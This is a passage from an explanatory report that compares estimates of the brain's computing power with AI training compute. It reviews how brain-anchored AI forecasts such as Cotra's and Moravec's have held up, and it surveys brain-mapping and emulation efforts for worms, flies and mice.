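Carlsmith shows how large the resulting error could be by applying the same method to a chip. A V100 has about 2×10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 ticks per second. An investigator who didn't understand the chip might allow 1 FLOP per transistor per tick and arrive at

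2×10^10 × 10^9 = 2×10^19 FLOP/s.

The chip performs 10^14, so this estimate is 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computing in the same way. It could also underestimate it, since a model that leaves out something essential won't do the brain's tasks. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower estimate more persuasive than the reasons for a higher one.

### How hard one neuron is to imitate

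Dendrites are the biggest challenge to the mechanistic sum. They can produce spikes of their own, and several inputs that arrive together on one branch can have more effect than the same inputs spread across the cell. The simplest models omit these effects, and their dendrites just pass inputs along to the cell body, which adds them up.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a reason why this might not cost much. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. A simple model adds them (1,000 FLOP) and then decides whether the total is enough to fire (say 10 FLOP), for 1,010 FLOP altogether. Now divide the dendrites into ten branches, each of which adds 100 inputs and applies a threshold of its own before the cell body combines the results:

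10 × (100 + 10) + (10 + 10) = 1,120 FLOP.

The second model can do more interesting things with only 11% more computing. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more branches than inputs, so on these figures the computing required can rise at most about elevenfold. This argument assumes that you already count computing for every input at every time step. If you count it only when spikes arrive, as Carlsmith does, but recalculate hundreds of branches every millisecond, the total could rise a hundredfold or more.

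David Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a rat's pyramidal neuron, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex. To predict the neuron's spikes to the millisecond from the inputs at its synapses, they needed a network with five to eight layers. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which respond more strongly when the voltage around them is already raised, so that neighbouring inputs reinforce each other. When the team removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

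Carlsmith worked from a 2020 version of the study, in which the network had seven layers, and calculated what it would cost to run. The first layer combines the last 35 milliseconds of 1,278 inputs in 128 different ways, and each of the other six does the same with the 128 outputs of the layer before:

1,278 × 35 × 128 + 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 9 million multiplications and as many additions.

That is nearly 2×10^7 FLOP per millisecond, or 2×10^10 FLOP/s. Running one such network for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons would take 2×10^21 FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's preferred estimate for the whole brain.

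There are several reasons to expect the real requirement to be lower. The network spends more than half its operations on the first layer, where nearly all the inputs at any moment are zeros. A suitable program could skip these, but that would cut the total only by a factor of two or three. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might well be enough. They also required very precise predictions, and nobody knows how much of that precision affects what a brain can do. The network imitates a simulation, and it isn't clear how closely the simulation matches a living neuron.

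The evidence that simpler models are good enough also has a gap. When researchers inject current directly into the cell body, simple models predict between 60% and 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons. But this method bypasses the dendrites, where most of the suspected complexity is.

Ido Aizenbud and colleagues proposed the Functional Complexity Index in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (2025). The index measures how badly an artificial network of a fixed size reproduces a neuron's responses to its inputs, so neurons that are harder to imitate score higher. The team compared pyramidal neurons from different layers of the human and rat cortex, and the human neurons scored significantly higher. They attribute the difference mainly to the area and branching of the human dendrites and to denser, more sharply responding NMDA receptors.

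If human neurons are harder to imitate than rat ones, an estimate for the human brain based on a rat neuron could be too low. But we can't tell from the scores by how much, because they measure how well one network imitates a neuron, not how large a network would have to be to imitate it well. A neuron with twice the score doesn't necessarily take twice as much computing to imitate.

A more basic problem is that imitating the brain may take more computing than thinking does. Carlsmith points out that even if predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, the hurricane can't necessarily do what a supercomputer can. A device that scrambled its inputs by some elaborate rule would also take a lot of computing to imitate, yet it would be useless for thinking. A neuron's complexity adds to the computing needed for thought only if the brain uses that complexity.

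Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this by teaching a living neuron a task that normally takes a multi-layer network, such as recognising handwritten digits. If a single neuron could learn that, it would be strong evidence that neurons do far more computation than Carlsmith's calculation allows. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could learn such a task.

### Scaling up from a part of the brain

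In the functional method, you find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, note how much computing the job takes, and scale up to the whole brain. This way, you don't have to decide what matters inside a neuron.

Moravec's estimate for the retina counted only the detection of edges and movement. The retina also anticipates where a moving object is going, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusts to different levels of light. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict how the retina's output cells fire in response to natural images. Carlsmith roughly estimates that a network based on salamander retinas needs about 10^7 FLOP/s per output cell and one based on primate retinas about 10^8. For a million output cells, this gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure.

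Scaling an estimate for the retina up to the whole brain means multiplying it by about 1,000, based on the smallest brain-to-retina ratio of neurons, or by up to a million, based on synapses. Moravec's figure then becomes 10^12 to 10^15, and the newer ones become 10^16 to 10^20. Much of the gap may arise because Moravec estimated the computing needed to do the retina's job, while the newer networks are meant to reproduce its spikes.

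Carlsmith suspects that these networks use much more computing than the job requires. The salamander network needs about 2×10^10 FLOP/s to predict 2,500 output cells from an image of 50 by 50 pixels. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, needs half as much to process ten larger images a second. It presumably detects edges, as the retina does, before recognising the objects.

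Carlsmith also used EfficientNet-B2 for an estimate based on the visual cortex. The program takes about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so keeping up with a person takes 10^10 FLOP/s. His middle estimate assumes that recognising images occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's neurons, and that doing it as well as a person would take 100 times as much computing as the program uses:

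10^10 × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10^15 FLOP/s,

10^10 × 100 ÷ 0.0001 = 10^16 FLOP/s.

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the study, Carlsmith (2020) calls these assumptions "very made-up". The visual cortex does much more than classify images. In mice, the cells there that respond to images also respond to the animal's own movements. Carlsmith compares estimating how much of the cortex's work an image classifier does to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" The estimate also depends heavily on the task chosen, since a program that also locates each object in the picture takes about 300 times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2. He treats the result as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't much too low.

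### Twenty watts and the Landauer limit

Landauer's principle says that erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat. Erasing information leaves a computer with fewer possible states, and the second law of thermodynamics then requires the disorder in its surroundings to rise. The minimum energy is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At the brain's temperature of about 310 kelvin, this comes to

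1.38×10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3×10^-21 joules per bit.

A brain that runs on 20 watts therefore cannot erase more than

20 ÷ (3×10^-21) ≈ 7×10^21 bits per second.

An ordinary FLOP turns two numbers into one, so it erases at least as many bits as one number contains. An ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could therefore do at most about 10^21 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. Real designs also erase bits at the intermediate steps. The most efficient common circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers erases about 512 bits, which lowers the maximum to roughly 10^19 FLOP/s.

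These figures limit what a conventional computer could do on 20 watts, but they don't strictly limit the computing needed to match a brain. The brain may not use anything like FLOP, and computing without erasing bits is possible in theory. For example, the product of two large primes determines which primes they were, so a machine could in principle recover them from the product without erasing anything, while an ordinary computer would need an enormous number of operations to find them.

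Most of the experts who discussed the limit with Carlsmith thought that matching the brain would take far less than 7×10^21 FLOP/s, mainly because the brain is much less efficient than physics allows. A single spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the energy needed to erase one bit. Christiano estimated a maximum from the brain's use of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. The brain uses at most about 2×10^20 ATP molecules a second, and he was very confident that it would need at least ten of them to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. That gives a maximum of 2×10^19 FLOP/s.

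This reasoning seems sound, but it depends mostly on a judgement about how wasteful biology is and very little on Landauer's principle. Carlsmith makes the same point and doesn't regard the limit as certain.

### Comparing how brains and computers move information

A processor is of little use if data can't reach it, so a well-designed machine has computing and communication in sensible proportion. You can guess how much computing the brain does from how fast it moves information. Carlsmith didn't check the estimates other people had made this way.

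AI Impacts, a research group, estimated the brain's computing power using a supercomputer benchmark that measures how many links of a large network a machine can follow per second. It counted each spike at a synapse as one link followed, which put the brain at 2×10^13 to 6×10^14 links per second. Eight of the largest supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link they followed per second, so the brain would correspond to about 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. This estimate starts from the same count of spikes as the mechanistic method and replaces that method's 1 to 100 FLOP per spike with a ratio from supercomputers, so it isn't really an independent check.

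Christiano estimated that neurons exchange about 10^11 bytes a second with their neighbours and 10^9 bytes a second over long distances. A V100 GPU moves 10 times the short-distance figure within the chip and 300 times the long-distance figure to and from other chips. If the brain's ratio of computing to communication is the same as the V100's, the brain would do no more than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

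But you could just as well compare memory. If each synapse stores about one byte, a brain holds 10^14 to 10^15 bytes, while a V100 holds about 3×10^10. Matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together would perform at least 3×10^17 FLOP/s. The estimate changes by a factor of thousands depending on which resource you match.

### What Carlsmith concluded

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do the brain's tasks, and puts the chance that they need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. That could leave a nearly 50% chance that the requirement lies somewhere between the two, a millionfold range. Neuroscientists have no consensus on how much computing these tasks need.

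The V100 comparison also shows how much depends on his assumption that memory is adequate. Ten V100s would supply 10^15 FLOP/s but at most 1/300 of the memory needed to store the synaptic weights.

### Estimates in papers from 2025 and 2026

Some later estimates reuse Carlsmith's figure. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) explicitly defers to it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts with 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 3×10^22 FLOP a year, and raises it to 10^24 FLOP a year (about 3×10^16 FLOP/s) for the hardest tasks to automate, on the grounds that the brain is very efficient. The model allows for an error of a factor of 100 either way. Cotra had made a similar adjustment, multiplying the same figure by ten. These adjustments are assumptions about how AI will compare with the brain and add no new evidence about the brain itself.

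For the brain's processing power, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 FLOP/s, the middle of a range from 10^15 to 10^17. It cites Sandberg and Bostrom as one of two sources for that range, but their own estimates run from 10^15 to 10^43, depending on how much detail a copy of the brain must include. It also lists a synapse as having roughly 4.7 distinguishable states, but the study it cites found 4.7 bits, or about 26 states. This error concerns memory and doesn't affect the processing figure, but it shows how numbers about the brain can change when one paper cites another. The paper explicitly uses the brain as a unit of measurement and doesn't claim that 10^16 FLOP/s would reproduce a mind.

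*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) has its own calculation. It allows 1,000 to 10,000 operations each time one of the brain's 86 billion neurons fires, and has them all fire 1,000 to 2,000 times a second:

8.6×10^10 × 1,000 × 1,000 ≈ 9×10^16 FLOP/s,

8.6×10^10 × 10,000 × 2,000 ≈ 1.7×10^18 FLOP/s.

A second calculation in the same paper gives 6×10^18. The firing rates are the theoretical maximum, set by how soon a neuron can fire again after a spike. With Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the same calculation gives 9×10^12 to 9×10^14 FLOP/s, which almost exactly matches his range at 1 FLOP per spike. The two estimates therefore differ only in the firing rate, not in how complex they take the brain to be, and the energy evidence strongly favours the lower rate.

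*AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) gives the highest round figure, 10^18 operations per second, in a table comparing the brain with computer chips. That is a thousand times Carlsmith's figure.

Two of these five papers start directly from Carlsmith's figure. Five papers are too few to show how common this practice is, but they do show that agreement on 10^15 may come from a shared source. The estimates that don't start from Carlsmith's figure are all higher, although none of the papers offers a new measurement that would explain why.

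### Where the powers of ten come from

The disagreement is mostly about what a model of the brain can leave out, and partly about quantities that researchers could count.

| Assumption | How much it changes the total | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The number of synapses | 10 times | Counts from more brains |
| The average firing rate | 10 times within Carlsmith's range | Recordings that don't favour active neurons |
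| FLOP per spike | 100 times | Knowing how synapses learn |
| Updating synapses every millisecond, not only when spikes arrive | 1,000 to 10,000 times | Knowing whether anything important happens at a synapse between spikes |
| Replacing Izhikevich's neuron model with the seven-layer network | About a million times | Recording all of a living neuron's inputs and outputs |
| Modelling groups of neurons instead of single ones | An unknown reduction | Knowing what the groups represent |

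More accurate synapse counts and firing rates would do the least to narrow estimates of the brain's computing power. Synapses are hard to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death, but even a perfect count would reduce the uncertainty by only one power of ten. The same is true of the firing rate, which is hard to measure because ordinary recordings tend to pick out the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire at all.

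To find out how detailed a neuron model has to be, researchers would need to see which inputs a neuron receives during normal behaviour and what it does with them. They currently can't record from or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once. It would also help to find the smallest network that imitates a neuron well, since Beniaguev and colleagues showed only that a large one works.

Even then, someone would have to know what the neuron is for. Researchers do know this for a few circuits, including a group of about 30 neurons that produces the rhythm driving the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit, and very different settings produced much the same rhythm. This suggests many of the details don't matter. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological machinery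 also lets it change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models can't do. A modeller who thought the circuit only had to keep time would have left out machinery it needs to make those changes.

Better recordings may not be enough to reveal what a circuit is for. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 6502 microprocessor, in which they could record and alter anything. They found interesting patterns in the data, but the methods didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

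## How forecasts based on the brain have turned out

Moravec and Kurzweil mostly forecast the price of computing, which anyone can now check. Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI, which hasn't happened yet, so people can test only the numbers she put into her model.

### Brain-scale computing for $1,000

In 1998, Moravec forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^14 instructions per second, his figure for the brain, at some point in the 2020s. This was a very good forecast for its age. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a graphics card for video games, went on sale in September 2020 for $699. It does up to 1.2×10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which are precise enough for most neural networks. On 32-bit numbers it does a quarter of that, and the $999 RTX 5080 of January 2025 still does only 5.6×10^13. For the forecast to hold by this stricter measure, the price of a given amount of computing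 power has to fall by almost another half before 2030.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast was too early. He expected $1,000 to buy 2×10^16 calculations per second around 2020, but doing that many 16-bit operations would take about 90 RTX 5080s, which cost about $1,000 each. His forecast depended on computing continuing to get cheaper as fast as it had in the 1990s. If the price halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, closing the 90-fold gap will take another 16 years.

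The largest supercomputers passed Moravec's figure in 2005, the year robot cars first finished a 132-mile desert course, and Kurzweil's in 2013, when the best programs could name the main object in a photograph. When the cheap hardware arrived in 2020, the leading language model was GPT-3. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing gets 25%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. The price of computing roughly halved in those three years, too small a drop to explain much of the improvement. OpenAI had spent far more on training GPT-4, and Moravec and Kurzweil didn't include training costs in their dates.

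Kurzweil has done better with his prediction that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, San Diego told GPT-4.5 to play a human character and had judges chat by text for five minutes with it and a person. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's own bet on the prediction requires a harder test, with two-hour interviews.

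### Effective compute grew three times as fast as Cotra assumed

In February 2026 Scott Alexander compared Cotra's assumptions with events on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He gave these growth rates for effective compute (the assumed rate for physical computing follows from the other two):

| What grew | Assumed, per year | Corrected, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computing in the largest training runs | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
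| Gains from better methods | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Better methods account for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Cotra forecast spending and the price of computing fairly accurately, but she ignored the possibility that developers would lengthen training runs.

Alexander took the corrected figures from John Crox, who in 2025 graded a related model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy. Crox took them from Epoch AI, which had data for 2020 to 2025 that Cotra and Davidson couldn't have had. He also used projections of what AI companies planned to do next, so the corrected figures are partly a forecast. The assumed 3.6-fold growth is higher than the 2.5-fold growth that Cotra's rates imply after 2025, presumably because she expected spending to rise faster before then.

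GPT-3 took about 3×10^23 FLOP to train. Cotra's median for a brain-sized network with a medium horizon was 3×10^34, or 10^11 times as much. At a constant rate of growth, developers cover that distance in

log(10^11) ÷ log(3.6) ≈ 20 years, or by 2040,

log(10^11) ÷ log(10.7) ≈ 11 years, or by 2031.

Cotra's own dates were later than 2040 because she expected growth to slow down.

Davidson's 2023 model adds the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. Its median was in the early 2040s, and Crox's faster growth rates alone moved it to late 2034. Alexander reports that the corrected figures move it to 2030, but Crox got to about 2030 by also assuming that the AI systems of 2024 could already do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which is much harder to measure than a growth rate.

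Alexander finds it encouraging that correcting one or two inputs would have made the forecast look prescient. This shows that Cotra's model was a sensible way to organise the question. But the corrected date only matches what people in the field believed in early 2026, and most of them were looking at the same trends. The corrected forecast will have succeeded if human-level AI arrives around 2030.

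### Why image classifiers misled her

Cotra's main evidence on how quickly methods improve was a study by Hernandez and Brown. It found that the efficiency of training a model to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, improved by roughly 70% a year. Cotra lowered this rate to about 30% for her forecast, but the actual rate turned out to be about 200%. Using the study's rate unchanged would have removed only about a third of her error.

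The rest came from using AlexNet's performance as the test. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the measured speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019 matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had found most of the ways to do it with less computing power. The test also couldn't detect methods that help only very large networks. Christiano's earlier chess tests had suggested that better software matters most for reaching new levels of performance.

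A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had settled the date in advance, and that if Cotra had used a faster rate, she would have adjusted something else to keep the result respectable. Alexander replied that hers was the only real study of the subject at the time, so she had little room to choose. The commenter pointed out that when Cotra shortened her median forecast to 2040 in 2022, she gave about five reasons, none of which was simply that methods were improving faster. Her revision shows that the model allowed earlier dates, but it's poor evidence of why she didn't choose them in 2020.

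### Training runs beside a human lifetime

Cotra calculated that a brain does about 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years. Developers have since gone well past that:

| Training | FLOP |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3×10^23 |
| One human brain to age 32 | 10^24 |
| Google's language model PaLM (2022) | 2.5×10^24 |
| Llama 3.1, largest version (2024) | 4×10^25 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10^26 |
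| Cotra's lifetime anchor, after her adjustments | 10^28 |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the Claude figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Some of these models were among the most capable in the world when they came out. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his post, adds that many took far less than 10^26.

Some of the best AI systems of 2026 were trained with less than 100 times the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood. Cotra's anchors ran as high as 10^41 FLOP, so the result could easily have been different. This slightly supports the view that the brain gives roughly the right scale.

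This is weak evidence, though, because training runs grow every year and pass every number on the way up. At 3.6-fold growth a year, the largest runs spend about seven years within a factor of 100 of any given figure. Nothing special happened at 10^24, either. PaLM passed it in 2022 and was nowhere near human level.

The totals are also similar for reasons that have little to do with the brain. Suppose a person hears 100 million words by the age of 32. Llama 3.1 trained on about 110,000 times as many, but used only about 3.5×10^12 FLOP on each, while the brain does 10^16 FLOP for every word it hears (it is doing a lot besides listening, of course). Llama therefore used about 3,000 times less computing per word, and

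110,000 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 40,

which is roughly how far its training exceeded the lifetime figure. Two enormous differences happen to nearly cancel out. If the anchor worked for the reason Cotra gave, you would expect the model to learn from something like a person's amount of experience.

There is a further complication, because Cotra stated her anchors in terms of the methods of 2020. If methods have improved threefold a year since then, 10^26 FLOP in 2026 does the work of

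10^26 × 3^6 ≈ 7×10^28 FLOP

in 2020. That is slightly above her adjusted lifetime anchor and more than 100 times below the next one up, a brain-sized network with a short horizon. She gave those two anchors a combined weight of 25%. Nearly all the rest went to anchors with medians tens of thousands of times higher than 7×10^28, or more. If human-level AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, most of her weight will have been on figures that were far too high. If it takes until about 2031, the medium-horizon anchor will look about right.

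Today's models haven't reached human-level thinking yet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Whether deep learning has been replaced

Yudkowsky thought that if AGI took until 2040, researchers would first make at least one more discovery as big as deep learning. Alexander judged in February 2026 that they hadn't yet. The closest thing he found came in 2024, when developers began using reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks, to train models to reason at length before answering. He called it interesting but too small to count.

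Figures that came out in November and December 2026 make it look bigger. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and reinforcement learning comes afterwards. IT之家 lists how well several OpenAI models predict text after pretraining, where lower is better, and how they score on an index of general ability:

| Model | Error in predicting text | Ability index |
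|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had by far the best pretraining, but o1 and o3 beat it because of the training OpenAI did after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from this later training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that improvement in the best index scores accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared.

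Cotra's formula, which used network size and number of examples, would not have accounted for this. But the reasoning models are still the same kind of network, and developers still train them by gradient descent. The change Yudkowsky had in mind would make Cotra's quantities irrelevant, and it hasn't happened.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attributes many recent gains to connecting models to conventional software that runs code and checks results, rather than to making the models larger. If so, some of the progress depends on an old approach that Cotra's model also left out.

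Alexander credited Cotra with expecting smooth progress, but progress may have stopped being smooth soon after he wrote. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that since early 2026 OpenAI's text-prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. The test uses a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement.

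If current expectations are roughly correct, Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's median was too late. Alexander also gives him credit for arguing that deep learning would either reach human-level AI quickly or be replaced by something else. But Yudkowsky expected a replacement in large part because he guessed that a much larger GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, and that guess looks wrong. Kaplan provides better support for Yudkowsky's view, writing that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do, while Alexander had credited the construction of giant data centres. Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource", which is compatible with his claim about algorithms if researchers need a lot of computing to find better ones.

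Karnofsky's lower bound of a 10% chance by 2036 has held up well. His upper bound for that year, 50%, now looks low to many forecasters.

### What forecasters use instead of the brain

Most forecasters have replaced biological anchors with measurements of AI itself. The best known is the time horizon from METR, the organisation where Cotra now works, which tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

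Cotra's horizon was the amount of experience it takes to judge a change during training, while METR's is the length of task a finished model can do. Alexander treats them as nearly the same and concludes that METR has ruled out the anchor with a horizon of seconds. But models pretrained mostly on predicting the next word, where the feedback is immediate, can work for hours. If anything, that favours Cotra's shorter horizons.

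Statisticians have found the trend more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

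A bigger worry is that these tasks are tidier than real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside two AI companies to estimate the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while extrapolations from the benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. The people whose times METR records are often new to the code, and an expert might do the same task in a tenth of the time, but that explains only part of the gap. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI. METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

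The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still uses effective compute but no longer takes the threshold from biology. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate how much effective compute is needed to automate programming, using METR's horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. They admit that nobody knows what horizon would be long enough, or whether any would. Yudkowsky made the same objection to the brain figure, although forecasters can watch AI systems approach the new threshold.

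In November 2026 the group moved its forecast dates much earlier, mainly because of a report by METR on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters think that in 2027 an AI company will probably have AI so good at research that the company would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down.

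Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi estimates the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%.

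Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", but she also called for far more and better evidence. Newer models can also be badly wrong. Three months before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as the group now thinks it is.

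## What brain maps and brain simulations have achieved

Forecasters could drop the brain once they had better measurements of AI. People who want to copy a brain can't do that, and they need three things:

- a wiring map, which shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses
- recordings of the brain's activity while the animal is alive
- rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs and how its connections change with experience

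The map doesn't show how strongly a synapse acts, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how readily a neuron fires, so modellers put these into their equations as adjustable numbers. They set the numbers using some of the recordings and test the finished model on the rest.

Researchers make the map from a dead brain. They preserve it, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron.

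Recording is harder because the animal has to be alive. To follow many neurons at once, researchers usually give them a protein that glows when they are active and film them through a microscope. They often film at only 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to catch every spike. Electrodes catch spikes, but from a few thousand neurons at most. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The table combines their figures with Schons's.

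| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Recorded at once | Most complete models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | All, in about ten animals | About half the neurons | 136 neurons, crawling towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | All imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Single circuits, such as one that controls the eyes |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole brain, feeding and grooming |
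| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% | 1 million neurons | Cortex, with estimated wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | Under 0.0001% | Tiny samples, in patients | Whole brain, with estimated wiring |

The best mouse recordings sample a million neurons about 20 times a second, or 2×10^7 measurements. Sampling all 70 million neurons 200 times a second would take

7×10^7 × 200 = 1.4×10^10 measurements a second,

or 700 times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of whole mammal brains to become feasible while recordings still cover only a small part of them. Anyone copying a mouse or human brain would therefore have to infer how most of its neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

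To study a brain's activity and structure together, researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva while it performed tasks, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons thinks somebody could build an accurate emulation of an animal this size within three to eight years, for about $100 million.

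### Forty years with the worm's map

In 1986, after 15 years of work, John White and colleagues published the neural wiring of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and couldn't handle the task, so they traced the neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. The map, pieced together from several worms, contains about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 electrical junctions. It cost roughly $16,500 per neuron in today's money.

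Nobody has yet written a program that does everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl, but its neurons drive its muscles without getting any information back from the body. BAAIWorm, from 2024, has this feedback, and its worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real one would. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons. Its builders didn't know how strong the synapses were, so they adjusted the strengths until the simulated activity resembled recordings from real worms.

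The map also leaves out some of the signals between neurons. In 2023 a team stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't go where the map suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Much of this signalling relies on molecules called neuropeptides. The worm has more than 300 of them, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included them.

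Another approach is to train models on recordings of neural activity without using the wiring. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on the neural activity of 284 worms, and the networks could predict later activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The researchers estimated that predicting nine times as far ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Sceptics often cite the worm against predictions of human brain emulation. Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record. As it crawls, its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and the best recordings of freely moving worms cover less than a third of the neurons. This is a fair explanation for the delay, but the delay still shows that a complete wiring map can exist for 40 years without anyone building a working copy.

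Wiring also differs between individual worms, as it does between people. Up to 40% or 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, yet both still show typical worm behavior.

### What the fly's wiring predicts

In October 2024, the FlyWire Consortium published the first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that proofreading the connectome's first version took 33 person-years.

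Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the map into a working model of about 127,400 neurons. They gave every neuron the same properties. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts and drifts back there when nothing happens, and it fires if the voltage reaches −45. When one neuron fires, it pushes each neuron it connects to by

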